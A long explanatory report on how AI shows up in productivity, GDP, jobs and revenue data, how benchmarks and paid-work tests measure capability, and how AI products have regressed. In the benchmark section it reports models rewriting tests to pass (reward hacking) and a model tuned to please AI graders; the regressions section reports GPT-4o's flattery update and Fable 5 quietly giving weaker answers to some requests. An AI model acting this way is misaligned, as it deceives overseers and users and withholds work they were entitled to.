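If AI were behind the growth, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Economists at the St Louis Fed tested this, as Keynes describes in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* They asked workers how much time AI saved them and averaged the answers for each industry. Then they compared each industry's productivity growth from the launch of ChatGPT to the second quarter of 2025 with its own trend from 2015 to 2019. Industries such as software were growing quickly long before ChatGPT, so simply ranking industries by recent growth would have made that earlier lead look like an effect of AI.

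Industries whose workers saved more time had sped up more, with information services and professional, scientific and technical services standing out. The link grew slightly stronger when Keynes's update added another quarter of data.

This doesn't prove that AI caused the gains. Subtracting the old trend accounts for differences between industries that existed before 2020, but not for later events that affected the same industries. Technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic and then cut staff, which would raise output per hour in the industries that use AI most. Innovative firms may also adopt AI early and do well for other reasons. The time savings are also workers' own estimates. In Britain, Tera Allas, a senior adviser to McKinsey, found no sign that industries using more AI had unusually fast productivity growth.

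Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted American industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Information, finance and business services are the most exposed, while construction, transport and hospitality are among the least exposed. Productivity is growing faster in the most exposed group, but it was already doing so before generative AI, and the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady. This test is coarser than the St Louis Fed's, since an average over all of finance can hide a change in one part of it. Together, the two results suggest that any effect is still confined to a few industries.

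Another study, which the economist Jonathan Haskel worked on, credits software investment with as much as half of the rise in American productivity growth from 2012–2017 to 2017–2024. This effect is much larger, but it covers all kinds of software, most of which has nothing to do with chatbots.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone gets useful work out of it, because building and equipping data centres counts as output. The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025.

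That estimate doesn't subtract imports. When an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million of investment and subtract $100 million of imports, so GDP doesn't change. If the company also pays local contractors $20 million to build the data center, GDP rises by $20 million. Soto and colleagues subtracted imports for the whole boom and found that AI-related spending still added noticeably to growth from 2025 to early 2026. The amount varied widely, and in quarters when imports jumped, they offset much of the gain.

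Goldman Sachs expects annual AI spending on equipment and intellectual property to pass $900 billion by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion a year later, nearly 4% of the American economy, according to *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The bank expects this spending to add only 0.6 points to GDP growth in 2027, or 0.2 points without semiconductor investment, which the official investment figures undercount.

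This spending reflects investors' expectations of future demand. Whether it pays off depends on output elsewhere, such as more finished cases at a law firm, cheaper software, or a drug that reaches patients sooner. The Economist reports that research at the San Francisco Fed found productivity gains close to zero after excluding the part of output that came from investment. The boom has also made memory chips more expensive for other buyers, and Carollo and colleagues find that such effects were large enough to raise American inflation.

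### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson explains the weak early figures with the productivity J-curve, a theory he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. According to this theory, statisticians count the cost of reorganising a firm but not what that work produces.

A firm with 100 workers makes 1,000 units a year. One year, ten of them stop making units and redesign the work around AI. The other ninety make 900 units, and measured output per worker falls by 10%. But the firm now owns something valuable, a better way of working, just as it would if the ten had built a machine. If the new method then lets all 100 workers make 1,050 units, the figures look like this:

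| | Units made | Measured output per worker | Change | Output per worker if the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10.0 | | 10.0 |
| Redesign year | 900 | 9.0 | −10% | 10.0 |
| After | 1,050 | 10.5 | +17% | 10.5 |

The last column values the redesign at the 100 units that the ten workers would otherwise have made. By that measure, productivity never fell and later rose by 5%. In the official statistics, the technology first looks harmful and then looks more than three times as good as it is. The firm recovers its 100 lost units after two years.

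The J-curve can hide much growth in national figures only if firms do a very large amount of uncounted work. To lower measured growth by one point for a year, American firms would have to move about 1% of all work hours, roughly 1.6 million full-time jobs, into uncounted redesign. To lower growth by a point again the next year, they would have to move another 1%, because the J-curve holds growth down only while the uncounted work keeps increasing. In the example, if the same ten workers went on redesigning, output would stay at 900 and growth would be zero instead of negative.

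Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that the United States was leaving the investment phase and entering a "harvest phase". The data fit this poorly. Productivity's only recent dip came in 2022, too early for generative AI to have caused it, and productivity grew at a good pace right after ChatGPT appeared. Executives who spend 1.5 hours a week with AI have probably not redesigned much yet. The Economist also thinks the reorganisation has barely begun, so if AI follows the J-curve at all, most of the dip may still lie ahead. Other gains could have hidden a small dip, in which case nobody can find it in the national figures.

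Without a stated test, the theory can fit any result, because its supporters can interpret weak growth as a sign of investment and strong growth as the return on it. Three kinds of data could show that the theory is wrong for AI.

Firms that redesigned their work in the mid-2020s should at first fall behind similar firms that bought the same tools without changing how they work, then later overtake them. If they are not ahead by about 2030, the redesign did not build the asset that the theory assumes. Productivity should also grow faster in exposed industries than in others, by a wider margin than before 2020. Soto and colleagues name this widening gap as a sign of broader change, along with evidence that investment is raising productivity. The hidden work must also show up in training budgets, consultants' bills and staff hours. If those stay small while productivity stays flat, the simpler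 explanation is that AI isn't adding much.

The tests work best on direct counts of output, such as contracts drafted or patients treated, but statisticians often estimate the output of services from revenue. If a law firm halves its fee for a contract because AI writes the first draft, and it drafts as many contracts as before, its revenue from them halves. Unless the price statistics reflect the cut, the firm seems to produce half as much.

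### Jobs, especially first jobs

Most firms report that AI has not changed the size of their staff. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months, and Tabarrok compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, when far more firms used AI, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease, and 95.7% no change. In the first round, about 5% of firms used AI, yet 5.4% reported an effect on their staff, so some of those answers are probably noise.

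Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a small share of all layoffs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such job cuts at American companies between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of the roughly 1.6 million people whom American employers lay off or discharge each month. The monthly count varies widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK. Companies may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, but the counts also leave out jobs that firms chose not to advertise because of AI.

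Goldman Sachs also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished. Using a model, the bank estimated that the industries AI affects had a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026, according to UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис*. The unemployment rate in November was 4%.

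The clearest early signs concern people at the start of their careers. Soto and colleagues cite research by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, who found that AI affects younger workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Brynjolfsson reported a drop of roughly 16% in new hires in fields exposed to AI. In an OECD survey, nearly half of employers that had cut jobs because of AI said younger staff had suffered more, while 9% said older or more experienced staff had, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*. But only 11% of employers using AI had cut staff in the previous year, and more than three times as many had added staff.

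Slower hiring of beginners has possible causes other than AI, above all technology companies' return to normal after hiring too many people during the pandemic. To separate the effect of AI from that of overhiring, researchers need to compare young and older workers in the same firm, and exposed and unexposed occupations in the same year. Overhiring would be a poor explanation for a decline that affected only young people in exposed jobs, across many firms and after 2023. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later.

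Early-career workers also sent many more messages than senior colleagues in the ChatGPT Enterprise records. A firm could conclude that AI makes juniors more valuable, or that seniors with AI no longer need them. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found signs that firms want fewer routine clerical roles and relatively more technical skills. Larger companies in the survey expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest growth.

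Workers' share of American business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The Anthropic economists' scenarios predict a decline, but the share had been falling for years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main reason.

### What customers pay

Revenue is a useful check on surveys because customers are spending their own money. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier.

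The $70 billion figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue that circulated in September counted the full value of sales that partners made on its behalf, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Anthropic's headline number includes such sales in full, while OpenAI's does not, so comparing the two makes OpenAI look smaller than it is.

A company that pays $1,000 a month for AI must expect at least $1,000 of benefit, so revenue gives a minimum estimate of what customers think the product is worth. OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue, which comes from customers worldwide, equals only about 0.15% of American GDP. Customers' expectations can also be wrong, and a firm may pay for a trial year and then cancel. Repeat purchases are better evidence, so the fourfold growth among ChatGPT Enterprise's existing customers is stronger evidence than the arrival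 of new ones.

Revenue does not yet cover the companies' costs. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Much of a loss like this can come from research and from training future models, so it doesn't show that each answer costs more than the customer pays. But investors are covering part of the costs, and demand might be lower if prices covered all of them.

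## Tests of capability: how to judge what a product can do today

Surveys, revenue and national statistics describe what people did with AI in past months, often with models that have since been replaced. Finding out what a product can do today requires testing it. AI companies publish many test scores with every new model, but most of those scores measure something narrower than what a buyer wants to know.

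### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. Its makers collect the tasks and decide what counts as a correct result for each. They set the conditions, such as the wording of the instructions, the tools a model may use and the time or money it may spend. Then they run each model on every task, mark the results and publish the share it solved.

Marking is the difficult part. The cheapest method is for a computer to compare the model's answer with a stored one or run the model's code through tests. A report or a logo has no stored answer, so test makers need either expert judges, who are slow and expensive, or a second AI model, which is cheap but less reliable.

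Every score also depends partly on luck. If a model solves 25 of 50 tasks, its true rate could be anywhere within about 14 percentage points of 50%, so a rival that scores 56% may be no better. With 500 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 4 points.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When Epoch AI added Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, as the newsletter Latent Space reported. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly all of it.

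Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, have also risen sharply. The best score was 8% in the paper that Phan and colleagues published in January 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Part of the rise comes from a change in conditions, because the newer model had tools and the 2025 models did not.

Scores started low partly because of how the makers chose the questions. Humanity's Last Exam tried each candidate question on the leading models of the time and dropped the ones they got right. METR (2026) writes that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years. A score near 100% therefore means that AI has passed the level of difficulty the makers picked, not that it has mastered a field, and an early score of 8% didn't mean that AI knew 8% of what experts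 know. Beyond that level of difficulty, scores bunch together, and a slightly better model looks the same as a much better one.

### How a score can mislead

Test questions can end up in a model's training data. A model that has read a published benchmark, or a discussion of its answers, may reproduce an answer without solving the problem. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school arithmetic problems that closely matched a popular public set. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, though the strongest ones scored almost the same on both sets.

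Developers can also train on tasks similar to those in a test without copying any of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published a description of each task in one of its main test sets, and that many of the tasks in one important range came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise its result by training on such contests, though the post doesn't show that anyone did. Keeping the tasks secret prevents the most direct forms of this, but then outsiders can't check whether the tasks are good.

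Some models get credit for a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests can rewrite the tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety risks, measured how often models do this in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a high benchmark score is more trustworthy for some models than for others. Even a low rate in staged scenarios isn't conclusive. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

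Poor instructions or a low effort setting make a product score below its actual ability. Most leading models have an effort setting that controls how long they work before they answer. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, but ties with its rivals one step lower. Somebody who types one vague request into a free version is testing a much weaker product than the one that makes headlines.

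The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified results, unlike much of the work people do. Accountants calculate depreciation, for example, but they also decide whether to believe a client's explanation, which is much harder to test. A benchmark full of depreciation questions would overstate how much of the job AI can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a selection bias and argues that it affects even tests of programming.

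In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff needed done. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index.

### Tests built on paid work

The Remote Labor Index uses paid jobs, including ones that are hard to mark. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 finished projects from 358 freelancers on the freelancing website Upwork. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, in 23 fields that include architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, but some very long ones raised the average to 29.

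Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced a test in which an AI agent gets the client's brief and files from a freelance project and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges compare the result with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good. The best agent reached 2.5% when the test was introduced in October 2025.

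| Published | Leading agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| first half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

*The last column is calculated from the rates.*

Fable 5's result was first reported as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, American export controls had interrupted the work after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

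The November figure comes from a leaderboard summarised in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Fable 5.2 came first, with a lead of 48 projects that is far too large to be luck. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

Better test conditions explain a little of the rise since 2025. In the July 2026 set-up, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticised every draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the project reached its spending limit, which was $50 for most models and $150 for the more expensive Fable 5.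 But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 reached only 6.3% and 8.3% with the same tools and the same kind of critic, so most of Fable 5's lead probably comes from the model.

If every project had used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each success would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), while the freelancers earned about $600 per project on average. Actual spending was lower because many projects finished below the limit. A client would also have to work out which results were good enough, which human judges did for the test.

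Welingelichte Kringen points out that the test leaves out conversations with clients and jobs that run for months, so a 41% success rate on these projects doesn't mean AI can do 41% of all remote work. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, but it can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%.

The Center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, adjusted so that its average matched the human results for four older models. On newer models, the AI judge accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One project asked for a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it should have shown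 was misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on office work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same field then compare the AI's work with the professional's without knowing which is which. Gizmodo reported that in the first results, in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47.6% of 220 tasks.

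A month later the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although that test, like GDPval, uses real work and a professional's result as the standard. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models produce well, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects need animation, sound or 3D models. Formatting may also have helped Opus 4.1 on GDPval, since graders especially liked its formatting and slide layouts. Its win rate was 45% for spreadsheets but only 14% for plain text, where there is little to format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The tasks also differ between formats, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of layout alone.

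OpenAI now reports scores on a second, internal version of GDPval. Artificial Analysis runs a public variant in which an AI model compares results in pairs and each model gets a chess-style rating. Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 1,890 points. These ratings rank models against one another but don't show the share of tasks they do as well as a professional, and the Center for AI Safety's experience suggests caution with any AI judge.

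### Why AI is good at some work and poor at other work

The Remote Labor Index shows the same jagged frontier that Dell'Acqua and colleagues found among consultants. Models did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. They failed at some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music from a recording or playing a video game to find its faults, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours. This undermines the use of time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability) for such a broad mix of work. Price is no better a guide. According to METR, OpenAI found no link between a job's pay and whether models could do it on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs.

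The unevenness also appears inside a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed tasks from the company's own researchers without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers a finished model's answers to users. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the overall success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

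Much of this pattern depends on whether a computer can check the result. During reinforcement learning, a computer can mark millions of attempts at a mathematical problem, but a choice of research direction may take a year to prove right or wrong, which gives the model little to learn from. Developers can also see at once whether a change to the model improved its mathematics, and they keep the changes that did.

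Automatic checks also help when people use the product. Suppose an agent writes a working program in 30% of its attempts. If automatic tests reliably identify a working program, the agent can keep trying, and the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

Without the tests, the agent can't tell which attempt to hand in, and the user gets a working program about 30% of the time. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way, so the real gain is smaller. The example also shows why "programming" is too broad a category. AI does very well on code with good tests, but it still often fails programming projects on the Remote Labor Index, where a person judges the finished application by opening it and trying to use it.

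METR has begun to test models on work that computers can't mark. It published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Over the same period, models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable results.

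Judgement is improving too. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one the researchers would want to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. Expert judges are expensive, so there are few results, and the experts may disagree.

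Generative AI already does some open-ended work well. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and wrote six playable games on the first attempt. It also planned a small business after reading the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick still finds important areas where the model falls well behind people, but says simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. These are one enthusiast's demonstrations with no pass mark set beforehand, so they show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

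### How to test a new product

The most useful test of a product uses the buyer's own work. Suppose a company has to match 400 supplier invoices a month with its orders and delivery notes, and a clerk paid $35 an hour needs six minutes for each. The work takes 40 hours a month and costs $1,400.

Before trying the AI, the company writes down the task and the pass mark, because an impressive demonstration makes people forgiving and users grow stricter as products improve. It picks 100 invoices from last year whose correct outcome it knows, including awkward ones with partial deliveries, foreign currencies or credit notes (which a supplier sends when it owes the customer money). The AI may match an invoice or pass it to the clerk. To pass the test, it must match at least 85% correctly, and at most 1% may be silent errors, meaning wrong matches made without warning.

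The company then tries the strongest model at its highest effort setting, with clear instructions and access to all the documents. If that fails, a cheaper model is unlikely to succeed. If it succeeds, the company can try cheaper options until the results get worse. thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks.

The same request can give a different result each time, so the company runs every invoice five times, for 500 results in total. The AI matches 455 correctly (91%), passes 35 to the clerk (7%) and makes 10 silent errors (2%). It fails the test because of the silent errors.

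The company also records the type of each error. All ten came from two credit notes, which the AI treated as ordinary invoices in every run. Running the task again would not have caught this, and a second AI might not have either, so the company sends all credit notes to the clerk. Toloka, which sells data for testing AI, looked at tasks that models from two different developers had both failed. In 71% of cases the two models shared at least one identical error, against a baseline of 30%.

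It now needs fresh invoices, because it chose the rule to fix errors in the old ones. It tests 300 and finds no silent errors, but the true rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 invoices would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. After 100 clean invoices, a rate of 3% would still have been possible. Rerunning the same 100 invoices would not help much, because it repeats the same cases.

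Next, the company works out how much staff time and money it would spend using the AI. The AI passes 40 invoices a month to the clerk, who needs four hours for them. Checking each of the other 360 takes two minutes. Fable 5.2 costs $8 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that it reads and $40 for every million that it writes. If an invoice takes 40,000 tokens of reading and 4,500 of writing, the AI costs 32 + 18 = 50 cents per invoice, or $200 a month. Real costs can differ widely. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* found that they depend on the instructions, the effort setting and the surrounding software, so the company should measure them during the test.

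Suppose 0.5% of the AI's matches are silent errors, or 1.8 a month, and each one costs $200 if nobody catches it. A clerk who checks one match in six would catch a sixth of these errors and miss 1.5 a month.

| | Clerk's hours | Clerk | AI | Missed errors | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk does everything | 40 | $1,400 | | | $1,400 |
| AI, and clerk checks every match | 16 | $560 | $200 | | $760 |
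| AI, and clerk checks one match in six | 6 | $210 | $200 | $300 | $710 |

*Invented figures. They leave out the cost of setting up the system and any mistakes by the clerk.*

The company should start by checking every match. Checking a sample looks slightly cheaper, but if the true error rate is 1%, which the test could barely rule out, missed errors would cost $600 and the total would rise to $1,010. After three months the clerk will have checked 1,080 matches, and the company will know the error rate well enough to decide whether checking a sample is safe.

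The company should keep its test invoices private and rerun them with every release, and when the supplier changes only the product around the model. The old invoices show whether the product has got worse, and a few recent ones keep the test close to current work. A product that fails is worth testing again within months, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% between July and November 2026.

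## Product histories: is today's AI the worst it will ever be?

When an AI product fails at something, its supporters often reply that today's AI is the worst anyone will ever use. The line goes back to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. The last of the four rules in *Co-Intelligence*, his 2024 book on working with AI, is "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use".

### Mollick's rule

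Mollick meant it as advice, because someone who tries AI on a task, sees it fail and never tries again will not notice when it starts to work. According to Wally Boston's review of his book *Co-Intelligence*, models had improved quickly in 2023, and Mollick expected companies to make them bigger and smarter and to build them into email, web browsers and other everyday software. "We're early, early days still," he said in a talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024) summarised. He told Big Think that AI's capability was doubling every five to nine months, and that even if developers stopped improving the models, connecting them to tools and fitting them to each industry would bring another ten years of gains.

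The book also describes four possible futures: no further progress, slow growth, exponential growth, and machines that surpass people at almost everything. NAB Amplify reports that Mollick called the first the least likely. He thought laws or lawsuits were more likely to cause it than a technical limit.

People who repeat the rule usually drop the word "assume" and turn it into a prediction, which can mean any of four things:

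- The best AI that people can get will not decline.
- The product that a particular person uses will not decline.
- The flaw that this person complains about will disappear.
- The improvement will be large and will come soon.

Only the claim about the best available AI is close to certain, and even that one failed for almost three weeks in 2026.

### Why the best available AI rarely declines

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Its developer can keep a copy, so if a new version is worse, the developer can run the old one again. Some developers also publish their models' weights, and once people have downloaded them, nobody can take the copies back.

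The best AI available therefore gets worse only if a government or company cuts off access to it, or if people can't afford it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it switched the model off for everybody, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Within five hours of the order, requests for Fable 5 returned an error message that pointed users to the older Opus 4.8, according to *Grounded*, from the newsletter AI Central.

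Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic's customers had spent 19 days with a weaker model that had completed about half as many projects on the Remote Labor Index as Fable 5. The restored version was slightly worse for programmers than before, because the new safeguards blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

Anthropic then planned to take Fable 5 out of its ordinary subscriptions a week after its return and charge for each use, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Having it read a short novel (about 100,000 tokens) and write a long report on it (10,000 tokens) would cost $1.50. After protests, the company kept the model in subscriptions until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Subscribers who couldn't pay extra would then have to go back to weaker models, although Fable 5 itself had not changed.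 By November its successor, Fable 5.2, was better and 20% cheaper per token.

A longer loss is possible if a government keeps a ban in place, or if prices rise when investors stop covering AI companies' losses. Published model weights limit how much worse the best available AI could get, though people still need powerful computers to run the models.

### Products that got worse

A product gets worse much more easily than the best available AI does, because a fault in its settings, servers or instructions affects users even if the model is as good as ever. OpenAI and Anthropic have described seven such declines in their reports.

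| Product | What went wrong | When | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | new training made it flatter users | 24–29 April 2025 | return to the earlier version |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, on some cloud services to 18 September | new routing rules |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | a wrong server setting put stray characters into answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | old setting restored |
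| Claude Haiku 3.5, probably others | faulty code for choosing the next word | 25 August to 4 September 2025, for Opus 3 to 12 September | old code restored |
| Claude Code | lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | higher default restored |
| Claude Code | program kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | bug fixed |
| Claude Code | an instruction to write less | 16–20 April 2026 | instruction removed |

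The flattery came from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to like agreement. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. The updated model praised users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first had liked it, though their approval was poor evidence of quality because flattery is pleasant. A few in-house testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. By the Sunday after the release the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

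The bugs of 2025 were ordinary engineering mistakes, but they took weeks to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how servers shared the work sent far more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one user could repeatedly get poor responses while a colleague noticed nothing.

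The word-choice fault shows how a repair can make a product worse. Claude picks each word from a short list of the most probable ones, and since late 2024 a patch had stopped its software from occasionally dropping the most probable word. Engineers removed the patch in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that the patch had been hiding. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in all three cases, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of heavy demand.

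The trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began when the company lowered the model's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that internal tests showed only slightly worse results at medium. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the effort, but most people kept the default, and after five weeks the company reversed the change.

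Meanwhile, Anthropic had introduced a bug. To save money, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a break of more than an hour. Instead it deleted the reasoning again with every new message, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automatic code reviews both missed the bug. Anthropic had also instructed the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction passed several weeks of tests, but a wider set that Anthropic ran after the complaints showed a 3% drop on one coding test.

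Customers noticed these problems before the company confirmed them. Stella Laurenzo, a manager at the chipmaker AMD, analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. The benchmark scores that other users shared as proof were weaker evidence. The researcher Paul Calcraft found that the scores came from different sets of tasks and differed only slightly where the sets overlapped.

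Anthropic's account doesn't fully answer Laurenzo, because the earliest change it lists dates from 4 March. A possible explanation is an earlier change that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, mentioned in mid-April. Since early February, the flagship model had set how much it reasoned about each task (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic did not treat this as a fault in its later report.

A company can also weaken a product on purpose. According to AI Central, Anthropic's Fable 5 at launch gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. Developers found it within hours, and within two days the company apologised and promised to announce each time it did this.

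All seven regressions in the table ended within about six weeks. But the table includes only regressions that the companies traced and admitted, so a slow decline that nobody traced would not appear in it. For a firm that wants to rebuild its work around AI, as factories did around the electric motor, even a few bad weeks can be expensive. Such firms can partly protect themselves by buying dated versions of models, which developers promise not to change. The Claude Code problems also did not affect customers who connected their own software directly to the model.

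### Models that people preferred

Users can permanently lose access to a model they prefer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT overnight. Many users protested that they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI can still run the model, but its former users cannot because the company has never published the weights.

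GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on almost every test, so OpenAI could fairly call the change an improvement. But many people did not get the high-scoring model, because ChatGPT routed each question to one of several versions of GPT-5. In a post that Willison quotes, Mollick complained that users who did not pay to choose a version sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within a single conversation.

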